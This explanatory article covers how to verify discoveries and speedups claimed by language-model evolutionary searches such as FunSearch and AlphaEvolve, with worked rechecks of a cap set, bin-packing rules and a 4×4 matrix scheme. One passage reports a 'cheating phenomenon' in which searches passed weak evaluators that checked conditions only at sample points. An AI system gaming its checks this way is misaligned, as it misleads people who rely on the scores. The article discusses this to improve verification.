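# Independent verification of discoveries and speedups claimed by language-model evolutionary search

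## How a search produces a claim, and what there is to check

Evolutionary search with a language model finds computer programs by trial and selection. The model rewrites an existing program, a separate piece of code runs the new version and scores it, and the highest-scoring versions go back to the model for the next round of rewriting. Since 2023, companies and academic groups have credited such searches with new mathematical constructions, faster code and savings in computing power. Outsiders have confirmed some of these results, while other results have needed correction.

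The method builds on genetic programming, a decades-old technique that evolves programs by mutating them and recombining their parts. Users of genetic programming had to design the mutation rules by hand, often separately for each problem. A language model trained on large amounts of code replaces those rules and generates changes that a programmer might try.

Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) describe FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in December 2023, as a language model paired with an automated evaluator that guards against the model's incorrect ideas. The system evolves one short function, ten to twenty lines of Python, inside a program that otherwise stays fixed. It needs around a million suggestions from a small, fast model. Its best-known results are cap sets, which are sets of grid points with no three in a line, and rules for packing items into bins.

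AlphaEvolve followed from the same company in May 2025. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), it evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and needs only thousands of suggestions from stronger models. It can also use hours of computing to score a single candidate. Its most famous result is a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications.

### The loop, step by step

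A hypothetical programmer wants a faster routine for sorting lists of numbers. She writes a slow but working insertion sort as the starting program, and an evaluator to test candidates. The evaluator runs each candidate on a thousand lists of eight numbers and compares every output with that of the standard library's sort, which serves as the reference implementation. It rejects any candidate that produces a mismatch. Otherwise, it returns a fitness score, which is the insertion sort's running time divided by the candidate's. The starting program therefore scores 1.

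Real set-ups are similar. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues wrote an evaluator of a few lines for the cap set problem. It returns the number of points if the set is valid and nothing if it isn't. They also wrote the surrounding program, which adds points one at a time in order of priority, and let the search change only the priority function. That function began as a single line giving every point a priority of zero. AlphaEvolve's users put special comments around the code that the system may change.

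Each round begins with a prompt. FunSearch's prompt contains two earlier programs, labeled version 0 and version 1 with the lower-scoring one first, followed by the empty heading of a version 2 for the model to complete. AlphaEvolve's prompts can also include scores, program output, instructions and research papers. Its model usually answers with edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement.

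The evaluator then runs the resulting program. FunSearch discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limit or produces an invalid output. AlphaEvolve can test programs in stages, starting with easy cases, so that it uses little computation on bad ones.

Survivors go into a database, and the system has to choose which of them to show the model next. Always choosing the single best one can trap the search, since every new program becomes a small variation on one idea. FunSearch therefore picks at random, with a bias towards high scores. It groups together programs whose scores agree on every input and picks group $i$ with probability

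$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

where $s_i$ is the group's score and $T$ is a positive number, the temperature. With a large $T$ all groups have nearly equal chances; as $T$ shrinks towards zero, the top group takes almost everything. FunSearch lowers $T$ as programs accumulate, then resets it and starts lowering it again. Within a group it favours shorter programs. It also keeps several populations apart and, every four hours, wipes out the half of them whose best programs score lowest. Each of these restarts from a copy of the best program in one of the surviving populations.

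After several hundred rounds, the search in the invented example finds a routine that scores 3. The model has replaced the loop with a fixed sequence of comparisons and swaps for eight positions. The programmer stops the search and keeps this routine, which is the artefact, or output, of the search.

In mathematics, the artefact is often a mathematical object that an evolved program finds, rather than the program itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a "search mode" in which AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for such an object. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. The programs can be hard to interpret, but the object is definite, and mathematicians can study it without understanding how the search found it.

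### Five claims in one announcement

Suppose the programmer now announces that an AI search has discovered a sorting routine three times faster. Readers may take her to mean that the routine sorts correctly, that it is faster than every known routine, that it will work on their lists as well as on hers, that it will speed up their software, and that the evolutionary search deserves the credit. The score of 3 supports some of these claims much better than others.

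The evaluator's acceptance is strongest as evidence of correctness, because the evaluator compared a thousand outputs with trusted ones. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) calls acceptance by an evaluator a strong warrant if the evaluator is reliable. If the programmer had skipped the comparison with the library and tested only whether the output was in ascending order, a routine that ignores its input and returns eight zeros would pass, and it would be extremely fast. A search can easily find such a routine, since the loop copies whatever scores well. Georgiev and colleagues encountered this problem with AlphaEvolve and call it a "cheating phenomenon". One source was evaluators that tested a condition only at sample points when the problem required it to hold everywhere. The remedy is a proof or a check that shares no code with the evaluator.

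Checking whether the routine beats everything known requires comparing it with the best alternatives, but the evaluator timed it only against an insertion sort, which is a weak baseline. The library's own sort may well be faster, and the evaluator never timed it against the candidate, even though it already used that sort as the reference implementation. In mathematics the baseline is the best earlier result, so somebody has to search the literature, and somebody who knows the field has to confirm that the search was thorough. Such a claim can also become outdated. Georgiev and colleagues noted in November 2025 that further work had already improved on some of the AlphaEvolve results announced that May. A record also doesn't show that nothing better exists. A valid set of 512 points proves that the largest possible set has at least 512, but proving an upper limit requires a different kind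 of argument.

When given nine numbers, the routine leaves the last one where it was. Its score is still 3, because the evaluator never tested it on nine numbers. The programmer needs a held-out test on inputs that weren't used in the search, such as longer lists, lists with repeated values, and lists already in order. Romera-Paredes and colleagues similarly evolved bin-packing rules on generated examples, then tested them on public benchmark sets. Held-out tests can't cover every case when a claim applies to infinitely many. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to write constructions meant to work for infinite families of prime numbers. The evaluator could test only some of the primes, so the rest required a proof. A claim about a single finite object, such as one set of points in eight dimensions, doesn't need a held-out test because there are no other cases to cover.

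The score is an even less direct measure of usefulness. A sorting routine that is correct and fast on every list does little for a program that rarely sorts, so the evidence has to come from the program as a whole, ideally from measurements before and after the change under comparable load. For pure mathematics, the nearest equivalent is whether other people build on the result. AlphaEvolve's constructions inspired two papers by Terence Tao, which is evidence of this kind, though Tao is also a co-author of the AlphaEvolve study that reports those papers.

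The score does not show whether the evolutionary search deserves credit for a routine, because a routine gets the same score however it was found. The programmer's prompt may have contained the hint that eight items need only a fixed list of swaps, or a thousand separate requests to the same model, with no selection between them, might have produced the routine anyway. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, make the general point that a discovery does not show that the method behind it performs well. Testing whether evolution helped requires comparing methods with the same language model, prompt, evaluator and budget, with evolution switched off in one of them.

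A small hint can greatly improve a search's results. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, a type of configuration in a finite grid. Without hints, it got stuck at sets well above the smallest known size. When they reran the experiment and told it what size was possible, it immediately found much better sets and eventually matched the known size. The hint was a single fact, and a fact like that is easy to leave out of a write-up.

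### Recheck and rerun

There are two ways to test a published result. A recheck tests the artefact itself, using code or mathematics independent of the search's evaluator. A rerun repeats the search to see whether it finds the result again.

Anyone can recheck the eight-number sorting routine without a language model or access to the search. Eight distinct numbers have 40,320 possible orderings, and a laptop can try them all. Because the routine only compares and swaps numbers at fixed positions, if it sorts all of these orderings correctly, it will sort any list of eight numbers, including lists with repeated values.

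A rerun might find a different routine, or nothing better than the insertion sort, but that would not make the original routine any less correct. A rerun may also produce the same false result if it uses the same evaluator and that evaluator has a gap.

FunSearch's largest cap set is easy to check, although the search that produced it is hard to repeat. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that only 4 of 140 experiments found the set, so most single reruns would fail. The set has 512 points, and a short program can check all of its roughly 22 million triples to confirm that no three points lie in a line. The low success rate bears on how much computation and luck the discovery took.

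Outsiders often cannot rerun a search anyway. DeepMind published a single-threaded version of FunSearch but not the distributed system it used in its experiments. AlphaEvolve is closed-source, so *CodeEvolve* (2025), a paper on an open-source alternative, relies on the numbers DeepMind reported for its comparisons. Georgiev and colleagues concede that randomness may make their results harder to reproduce, but they expect that the results can be fully reproduced with the information they give "and enough experiments". Gideoni and colleagues ask anyone who announces a discovery to disclose the prompts, starting programs and search set-up, because others may be unable to reproduce it without them.

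Point sets are easy to recheck because the check needs only the list of points and the definition they have to satisfy. The answer is the same on every computer. Problems like this are hard to solve but easy to check, and *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark built on that difference. The one complication is decimal coordinates. Two circles that should touch may overlap by a billionth of a unit, so the checker has to choose a tolerance, meaning how much numerical error to allow.

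A speed figure depends on the machine, the inputs and the baseline as well as the routine, and changing any of them can change the number. The sorting routine might score 3 on the programmer's laptop and 2 on a server with a different processor, and it might be slower than a well-tuned library sort. Timings also vary between runs on the same machine. To recheck the claim, an outsider needs the routine, the baseline's code, the exact inputs and comparable hardware.

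These problems predate language models. *Misleading Performance Claims in Parallel Computations* (Bailey, 2009) reviews twelve common ways of distorting performance figures, with examples from peer-reviewed papers. *Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems* (Hoefler and Belli, 2015) proposes rules for designing and reporting performance experiments so that others can interpret and reproduce them. The problems persist. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, had to correct the speedups it first announced for its AI CUDA Engineer, a search for faster GPU kernels (small programs that each run one operation on a graphics processor).

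### Speedups and what they are worth

A speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the new program's running time. If the insertion sort takes 6 microseconds to sort a list and the new routine takes 2, the speedup is 3. A value below 1 means the new program is slower. Percentages are less clear, because "50% faster" can mean either a speedup of 1.5 or half the running time, which is a speedup of 2.

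Engineers usually measure many cases and want one number for all of them. The common choice is the geometric mean, the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ speedups:

$$(s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_n)^{1/n}$$

Suppose the new routine is four times faster than the old one on shuffled lists and four times slower on nearly sorted lists. The speedups are 4 and 0.25, and their arithmetic mean is 2.125, which makes the new routine look more than twice as fast. If the new routine is the baseline instead, the old routine's mean speedup is also 2.125. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

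The geometric mean of the speedups doesn't show how much time a user will save. If shuffled lists and nearly ordered lists each used to take one second in total, and now take 0.25 seconds and 4 seconds, the geometric mean is exactly 1, but the total time has risen from 2 seconds to 4.25.

One more step leads from the part to the whole. Let $f$ be the share of a program's running time that the improvement affects, and let $s$ be the speedup of that part. Call the old running time 1. The unaffected part still takes $1-f$, the improved part now takes $f/s$, and so the speedup of the whole program is

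$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose a program spends a tenth of its time sorting and a new routine doubles the sorting speed, so that $f = 0.1$ and $s = 2$. The new running time is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 of the original, and the whole-program speedup is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Even if sorting took no time, the speedup would be only 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

Novikov and colleagues give both kinds of figure for AlphaEvolve's tuning of a matrix-multiplication kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models. The kernel's average speedup was 23%, and Gemini's overall training time fell by 1%.

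## FunSearch's cap sets and bin-packing rules

The FunSearch paper reports a 512-point cap set, which anyone can confirm with a few lines of code. It also reports rules for packing items into bins. Two outside teams retested these rules and found that they beat the usual method on the kind of items used to evolve them, but both teams question the value of that improvement.

### The 512-point set

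A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. The points here have eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible points. Three different points lie on a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. In two dimensions, for example, (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0) form a line. Players of the card game Set look for the same kind of line in four dimensions, with colour, number, shape and shading as the coordinates.

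Mathematicians know the largest possible size of a cap set only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. In dimension 8, the largest known cap set had 496 points, from a complicated combination of smaller cap sets, until Romera-Paredes and colleagues announced one with 512. There are about 10⁷⁷⁹ ways to pick 512 of the 6,561 points in that space, so nobody can try them all.

Checking one set is easy because any two points determine the third point on their line. Where the two points agree, the third has the same value, and where they differ, it has the remaining value. A set of 512 points has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs. The checker works out the third point for each pair and confirms that it isn't in the set. If `points` is a Python set holding the points, the whole recheck is:

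```
from itertools import combinations

assert len(points) == 512
for x, y in combinations(points, 2):
    third = tuple((-a - b) % 3 for a, b in zip(x, y))
    assert third not in points
```

The formula for `third` works because three values that are all equal or all different add up to a multiple of 3. A reader can do the same procedure by hand for the four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The third points for their six pairs are (0,2), (2,0), (2,1), (1,2) and, for two of the pairs, (2,2). None of these is in the set, so the four points are a cap set.

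An outsider also needs the points in the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues printed the evolved priority function and a simpler construction that they derived from it by hand. This construction builds the set from four groups of 128 points, and an outsider can start a recheck from it.

Another search has also found the set. *X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the language model writes programs with adjustable parts and a separate algorithm tries out the settings. It reached 512 points in 3 of 5 runs, compared with 4 of 140 for FunSearch. But its prompt included a hint to consider how each coordinate relates to the one at the mirrored position, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already pointed out that FunSearch's winning program compares exactly those coordinates. The hint gave the newer system an advantage, so the rerun is weak evidence about the power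 of the search.

### The bound for high dimensions

Mathematicians care more about how quickly cap sets can grow as the dimension rises. If $c_n$ is the size of the largest cap set in dimension $n$, the quantity they want is the capacity

$$C = \sup_n c_n^{1/n}$$

which is the smallest number that $c_n^{1/n}$ never exceeds. Roughly speaking, $c_n$ grows like $C^n$. Jordan Ellenberg, who is also a co-author of the FunSearch paper, and Dion Gijswijt proved in 2017 that $C$ is at most 2.756.

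A cap set of $M$ points in dimension $N$ shows that $C$ is at least $M^{1/N}$. The 512-point set in dimension 8 gives a lower bound of about 2.181, which is weaker than the 2.196 from the older 112-point set in dimension 6. The best bounds come from very large cap sets in hundreds of dimensions, which mathematicians build from smaller ones using an admissible set, which specifies how to combine them.

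An admissible set consists of vectors of length $n$ with entries 0, 1 and 2. Each vector has exactly $w$ non-zero entries, and no two vectors have them in the same positions. For any three of the vectors there must also be a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 0 and 1, or 0, 0 and 2, in some order. Each vector is one recipe. Every zero in it calls for a block of $b_0$ points and every non-zero entry for a block of $b_1$ points, and the conditions on the vectors prevent lines from forming when the builder puts all the results together. According to Zhai and colleagues, an admissible set of $s$ vectors produces a cap set in dimension $6mn$ with

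$$s \cdot b_0^{\,n-w} \cdot b_1^{\,w} \quad \text{points, where} \quad b_0 = 12\,m \cdot 112^{\,m-1}, \quad b_1 = 112^{\,m}$$

Here $m$ is a small whole number such as 4, 5 or 7, and 12 and 112 are the sizes of the six-dimensional building blocks. FunSearch's largest admissible set has $n = 24$, $w = 17$ and $s = 237{,}984$. With $m = 4$, the cap set lies in dimension 576, and the 576th root of its size is 2.2202, compared with the previous best bound of 2.2180. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement in 20 years but acknowledge that it is still far from the upper bound.

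The bound therefore depends on a general construction and a finite list of vectors. Rechecking the list takes more work than rechecking the 512 points, because the condition applies to triples and 237,984 vectors form about two quadrillion triples. A checker can skip most of them by using the set's symmetry, since triples that the symmetry maps to one another need only one test.

That symmetry came from both the search and a person. FunSearch first found a complete admissible set of length 12, which raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers read the program and noticed that it treated the coordinates in interchangeable groups of three. They then restricted the search to sets with this symmetry, which made much longer vectors feasible. Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, attributes the observation to Ellenberg and gives him "99.99% of the credit"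 for the exchange. That seems too much, because the search supplied the pattern, even though a mathematician had to recognize its use. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the complete sets of length 12 have the symmetry, yet all three runs that found a complete set found a symmetric one.

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, accepts the new bounds but objects to the excitement around them. He thinks FunSearch suits only a narrow range of problems and shows little mathematical understanding on the model's part, since the model merely sees two functions and writes a third. He goes too far in saying that nobody tells the model what problem it is working on, because comments in the published starting code mention cap sets. More importantly, he asks how many problems the team tried without success besides the four the paper reports, which anyone deciding whether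 to use FunSearch on a new problem would want to know. He also consulted two of the authors by email, and one of them, Alhussein Fawzi, told him that an earlier attempt to search for the constructions directly with reinforcement learning had not scaled to large problems.

Repeating the admissible-set search is affordable for a university group. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that one experiment takes two days on 15 GPUs and costs $800 to $1,400. All 15 of their runs beat the old bound. They also tried StarCoder, an openly available model, on sets of length 15. None of its five runs found a complete set, but StarCoder did find sets large enough to beat the old bound.

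Zhai and colleagues have since matched the 237,984 vectors, but they used FunSearch's problem specification, so the confirmation is only partly independent. They also claim a set of 1,270,863 vectors of length 27, which FunSearch had not tried, giving a bound of 2.2203. The formula does give 2.2203 for a set of that size, so only the validity of the vectors still needs rechecking. To five decimal places, the bound rises from 2.22023 to 2.22031, a gain of less than 0.0001.

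### The packing rules

In online bin packing, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to place each item before the next arrives. All bins have the same capacity, and the aim is to use as few as possible. Two simple, standard rules are first fit, which puts the item into the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which puts it into the fullest bin with enough room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved the function that scores the bins, measuring success by the number of bins used.

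One of the evolved rules uses a list of thresholds to score each bin by the space that would remain after placing the item. Bins that would have at most 7 units left get high scores, with tighter fits scoring higher. Bins that would have more than 21 units left get a middling score, and anything in between scores slightly lower. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives when one open bin has 75 units free and another has 100. Best fit puts the item in the bin with 75 and leaves a gap of 15, which will stay empty if no item is ever smaller than 20. The evolved rule puts it in the other bin and leaves 40 units, which a later item may fill.

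Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested this rule on four sets of benchmark problems from the OR-Library, a public collection. Item sizes range from 20 to 100, all equally likely, and each bin holds 150. The researchers evolved a different rule for bins that hold 100 and items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a hump-shaped curve that resembles the data in many scheduling problems. The table shows by what percentage the number of bins used exceeded a theoretical minimum.

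| Test set | Items per instance | Best fit | Evolved rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 120 | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 250 | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 500 | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 1,000 | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull | 5,000 | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull | 10,000 | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull | 100,000 | 3.79% | 0.03% |

On OR1, where an instance needs roughly 48 bins, the evolved rule's advantage of half a percentage point saves only about a quarter of a bin per instance. With 100,000 Weibull items, the rule saves around 1,500 bins out of 40,000.

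These results are easy to reproduce. All ten of Romera-Paredes and colleagues' Weibull runs beat best fit, with an average excess of 0.44% on the 10,000-item instances. Another team evolved its own packing rule, which also beat best fit on all four OR-Library sets (*Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models*, 2025). But the reliability of the search doesn't show what the resulting rules are good for.

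### What the retests found

The cap set is a single object, but whether a packing rule beats best fit depends on the item sizes, the number of items and the bin size. The original held-out tests used new items and longer sequences, but they were limited because they drew the items from the same distributions as the training examples.

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, also changed the distributions. They compared three FunSearch rules and two rules from a later system with five hand-made rules, including first fit and best fit, on 6,064 instances in 12 datasets. On fresh Weibull items like those in the original tests, FunSearch's Weibull rule did about as well as the FunSearch paper had reported. With 10,000 items, its excess was 0.37%, compared with 4.00% for best fit. On the wider collection, it came last in every dataset, including one of Weibull items with different parameters.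 It averaged 113.21% more bins than the minimum, while best fit averaged 5.85% more and ranked first overall.

The threshold rule for the OR-Library items held up much better. It came second overall and stayed close to best fit on most datasets, but was never the sole winner on any. Nobody could have predicted this large difference in how well the two published rules transfer from the original scores, in which the Weibull rule looked stronger.

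Sim and colleagues also tried to improve the evolved rules by adjusting the numbers in them, but this changed little. They suggest that no amount of tuning would make such specialised rules work on items from other distributions. Their experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because they tuned each rule only on items from its original distribution.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, did something close to that. They first worked out what the evolved rules do. For the threshold rule, reading the code was enough, and they found that several of its lines never affect the outcome. The Weibull rule was much harder. It computes a score from the item's size and each bin's free space, then subtracts from each score the score of the preceding bin in the list. Herrmann and Pallez had to record its decisions over 50,000 items and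 compare them with those of worst fit, a rule that always picks the emptiest bin in use. They concluded that the Weibull rule roughly does the following:

- If the item fills a bin exactly, use that bin.
- Otherwise, use the emptiest bin already in use, provided that more than about 20 units would remain.
- Otherwise, open a new bin.

The number 20 appears nowhere in the code. It suits bins of 100 when few items are smaller than 20, but there is no reason for it to suit bins of 1,000.

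Both evolved rules thus avoid gaps that are too small to fill later. Herrmann and Pallez turned this principle into a rule with two adjustable thresholds, $a$ and $b$. An item goes into the best-fitting bin if at most $a$ units would remain. Otherwise, it goes into a bin where at least $b$ units would remain, or into a new bin if there is none. With $a = 5$ and $b = 24$, their rule used on average 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's on the OR-Library distribution, and 2.71% fewer than best fit. On the Weibull distribution, a version with $a = 1$ and $b = 21$ beat FunSearch's rule by 0.12%. Finding good thresholds took minutes on a laptop. They had asked in the slides of an earlier talk, *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics* (2025), whether two nested loops could replace the evolutionary search.

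Their rule doesn't always improve on best fit either. They tested it only on uniform and Weibull distributions and chose new thresholds for each distribution. Like FunSearch's rules, it needs many items, because leaving a large gap helps only if later items fill it. With fewer than about 90 items, best fit beats FunSearch's threshold rule even on the distribution that rule was evolved on. OR1 instances have 120 items, only slightly more than that, which explains why the difference there is just a quarter of a bin.

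All these retests were possible because the FunSearch team published the evolved functions as code. Other researchers have overlooked some of these functions. Zhai and colleagues left FunSearch's Weibull results blank in their comparison, saying the rule wasn't open source, although both retests ran it.

The remaining dispute is about the word "discovery". Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the item distributions as well studied. Herrmann and Pallez searched for earlier work on online packing with these distributions and found none, so they suspect that nobody had tried hard to beat best fit there. This overstates the case for Weibull items, since one of the datasets that Sim and colleagues used comes from an earlier paper on online packing. But best fit is still a weak baseline, because it doesn't use the item distribution, while FunSearch's rules evolved to exploit one. The FunSearch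 paper mentions older evolved rules that beat best fit by remembering past items, but its results table does not include them.

Herrmann and Pallez also checked whether other researchers had used the rules. As of October 2025, they counted 744 papers citing the FunSearch paper, 91 of which mentioned bin packing, and found none that built on the evolved rules themselves. Their own two-threshold rule arguably does build on them, since the FunSearch paper had already described the strategy of accepting a tight fit and otherwise leaving a larger space. Herrmann and Pallez also concede that knowing a rule better than best fit existed may have helped them find theirs.

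## AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices

The textbook way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and in May 2025 Novikov and colleagues announced that AlphaEvolve had found one that takes 48. Like the 512-point cap set, the new method is a finite object that anyone can check exactly, and outsiders have confirmed it. DeepMind presented it as the first improvement in 56 years, which overlooked a 2024 paper. It is still unknown whether the method makes any program faster.

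### Seven products instead of eight

To multiply a matrix $A$ by a matrix $B$, one combines each row of $A$ with each column of $B$. The entry in row $i$ and column $k$ of the product $C$ is the sum of $a_{ij}b_{jk}$ over all $j$. For 2×2 matrices each of the four entries needs two multiplications, so the textbook method needs eight. Strassen's method needs seven. It first computes

$$\begin{aligned}
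p_1 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & \quad p_2 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11}\\
p_3 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & \quad p_4 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})\\
p_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22} & \quad p_6 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
p_7 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22}) & &
\end{aligned}$$

and then adds and subtracts these products to get the four entries:

$$\begin{aligned}
c_{11} &= p_1+p_4-p_5+p_7 & \quad c_{12} &= p_3+p_5\\
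c_{21} &= p_2+p_4 & \quad c_{22} &= p_1-p_2+p_3+p_6
\end{aligned}$$

The second entry is the easiest to follow. It is $p_3+p_5 = a_{11}b_{12} - a_{11}b_{22} + a_{11}b_{22} + a_{12}b_{22}$. The two middle terms cancel and leave $a_{11}b_{12}+a_{12}b_{22}$, which is correct.

The method saves one multiplication but uses 18 additions and subtractions instead of the textbook method's 4. This isn't worthwhile for single numbers, but it is when the entries are themselves large matrices, because multiplying two large matrices takes far longer than adding them. Strassen's formulas still hold for matrix entries because every product keeps the part from $A$ on the left and the part from $B$ on the right.

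A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Strassen's method multiplies two such arrangements with seven block products, and each block product takes seven multiplications, which makes 49. Larger matrices need more levels. In general, a method that multiplies 4×4 matrices of blocks with $r$ products can multiply matrices with $n = 4^k$ rows using

$$r^k = n^{\log_4 r}$$

multiplications. With $r = 64$ the exponent is 3. With Strassen's 49 it is $\log_4 49 = \log_2 7 \approx 2.807$, and with 48 it is about 2.792.

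For matrices with 4,096 rows, where $k = 6$, the textbook method takes 68.7 billion multiplications, Strassen's takes 13.8 billion, and a 48-product method takes 12.2 billion, 12% fewer than Strassen's. Theorists have proved much lower exponents. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, give the current best bound on the exponent as about 2.371, but they add that many of the methods behind such bounds are faster only for astronomically large matrices.

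### A check with 4,096 equations

The artefact here is a multiplication scheme, which is a list of coefficients. Product number $t$ multiplies a combination of entries of $A$ by a combination of entries of $B$, and each entry of $C$ is a combination of the products:

$$m_t = \Big(\sum_{i,j} u_t(i,j)\,a_{ij}\Big)\Big(\sum_{j,k} v_t(j,k)\,b_{jk}\Big), \qquad c_{ik} = \sum_{t} w_t(i,k)\,m_t$$

The scheme is correct if every unwanted term cancels and every wanted term survives exactly once. In symbols,

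$$\sum_{t=1}^{48} u_t(i,j)\,v_t(j',k)\,w_t(i',k') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i=i',\ j=j',\ k=k'\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

for every choice of the six indices. These are the Brent equations. The left side is the coefficient of $a_{ij}b_{j'k}$ in the entry $c_{i'k'}$. In Strassen's scheme, for example, the term $a_{11}b_{22}$ must vanish from $c_{12}$, and it does, because $p_3$ contributes −1 and $p_5$ contributes +1.

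Each index runs from 1 to 4, so there are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ equations. The right side is 1 in 64 of them and 0 in the rest. Each left side has 48 terms, so checking them all means adding about 200,000 terms, which takes a laptop very little time.

AlphaEvolve's coefficients are fractions and fractional multiples of $i$, the square root of −1, which a computer can handle exactly, so the checker needs no tolerance. If an evaluator accepted small errors, a near-solution could be mistakenly counted as a record, because some combinations of coefficients come arbitrarily close to solving the Brent equations with fewer products than any exact solution has. Dario Bini and colleagues used this effect in 1979 to build a method for approximate matrix multiplication.

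If the equations hold, the scheme works for every pair of complex 4×4 matrices, so the calculation is a complete proof. Repeating it in a proof assistant, a program that verifies each logical step, would only rule out a bug in the checking code.

Besides substituting the numbers, outside researchers have converted the scheme into another with different coefficients. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) did this in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, which includes a verification command for the algebra program Maple. Because the conversion is reversible, AlphaEvolve's scheme is valid if theirs is. Moran and colleagues later did the conversion by a different procedure.

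### The first improvement in 56 years

Novikov and colleagues claimed the first improvement in 56 years over Strassen's algorithm for 4×4 matrices with complex entries. Four other results are relevant to that claim.

The oldest predates Strassen's paper. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a way to multiply matrices of numbers that rests on the identity

$$x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 = (x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1) - x_1x_2 - y_1y_2$$

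Here the $x$ values come from a row of $A$ and the $y$ values from a column of $B$. The product $x_1x_2$ depends only on the row, so it can be calculated once and reused for every entry in that row. Similarly, $y_1y_2$ can be calculated once for each column. For 4×4 matrices, the 16 entries need two products each, and the four rows and four columns need two each, for a total of 32 + 16 = 48 multiplications. Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 in 1970.

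A method that uses fewer multiplications than AlphaEvolve's for one pair of 4×4 matrices of real or complex numbers has therefore existed since 1970. But expanding the right side of Winograd's identity produces $y_2x_2$ where the left side has $x_2y_2$, and these products are equal for numbers but usually different for matrices. The identity therefore fails when the entries are themselves matrix blocks, so Winograd's and Waksman's methods cannot be applied recursively or used to lower the exponent of matrix multiplication. The comparison with Strassen makes sense only among schemes that work on blocks, and the field usually limits comparisons to those schemes.

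AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system based on reinforcement learning, found a block scheme with 47 products in 2022. The scheme works only in characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, as in single-bit arithmetic. Some of its unwanted terms add up to even numbers, which count as zero only in characteristic 2. The 2025 claim is restricted to matrices with complex entries, so it fairly excludes this result.

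In November 2024, half a year before DeepMind's announcement, Igor Kaporin published a paper on finding complex solutions of the Brent equations. Dumas and colleagues cite it in a footnote as an earlier announcement of a similar result. Moran and colleagues list a 48-product scheme by Kaporin with complex coefficients alongside AlphaEvolve's.

| Method | Year | Products for 4×4 | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
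| Winograd | 1968 | 48 | numbers only, not blocks |
| Strassen, applied twice | 1969 | 49 | numbers and blocks of any kind |
| Waksman | 1970 | 46 | numbers only, not blocks |
| AlphaTensor | 2022 | 47 | numbers and blocks in characteristic 2 |
| Kaporin | 2024 | 48 | complex numbers and blocks |
| AlphaEvolve | 2025 | 48 | complex numbers and blocks |

AlphaEvolve did improve on Strassen for complex matrices, but it wasn't the first to do so. Kaporin's paper was only six months old at the time, so a literature search could easily have missed it. DeepMind does not appear to have responded publicly about priority.

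### Removing the complex numbers

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) questioned whether the scheme saves multiplications on real matrices, the most common kind in practice. The scheme multiplies some entries by $i$ before forming the products, and a product of two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. If only one of the 48 products were complex, the total would be 47 + 3 = 50 real multiplications, and if all were, it would be 144. Both totals exceed Strassen's 49. Davis, who says he isn't an expert on matrix multiplication, concluded that the result probably had little practical value.

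His arithmetic is right for the scheme as DeepMind published it. The objection doesn't affect the exponent, since using three real multiplications for each complex one changes only the constant in front of $n^{2.792}$. But that constant would decide which method is better in practice, because $3 \times 48^k$ falls below $49^k$ only from $k = 54$, which means matrices with about $3 \times 10^{32}$ rows.

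In the first version of their article, from June 2025, Dumas and colleagues gave an equivalent scheme with 48 products and only rational coefficients. This scheme multiplies real matrices using 48 real multiplications, so the objection no longer applies.

Their conversion uses a change of coordinates. Take any three invertible 4×4 matrices $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. Then

$$(XAY^{-1})(YBZ^{-1}) = X(AB)Z^{-1}$$

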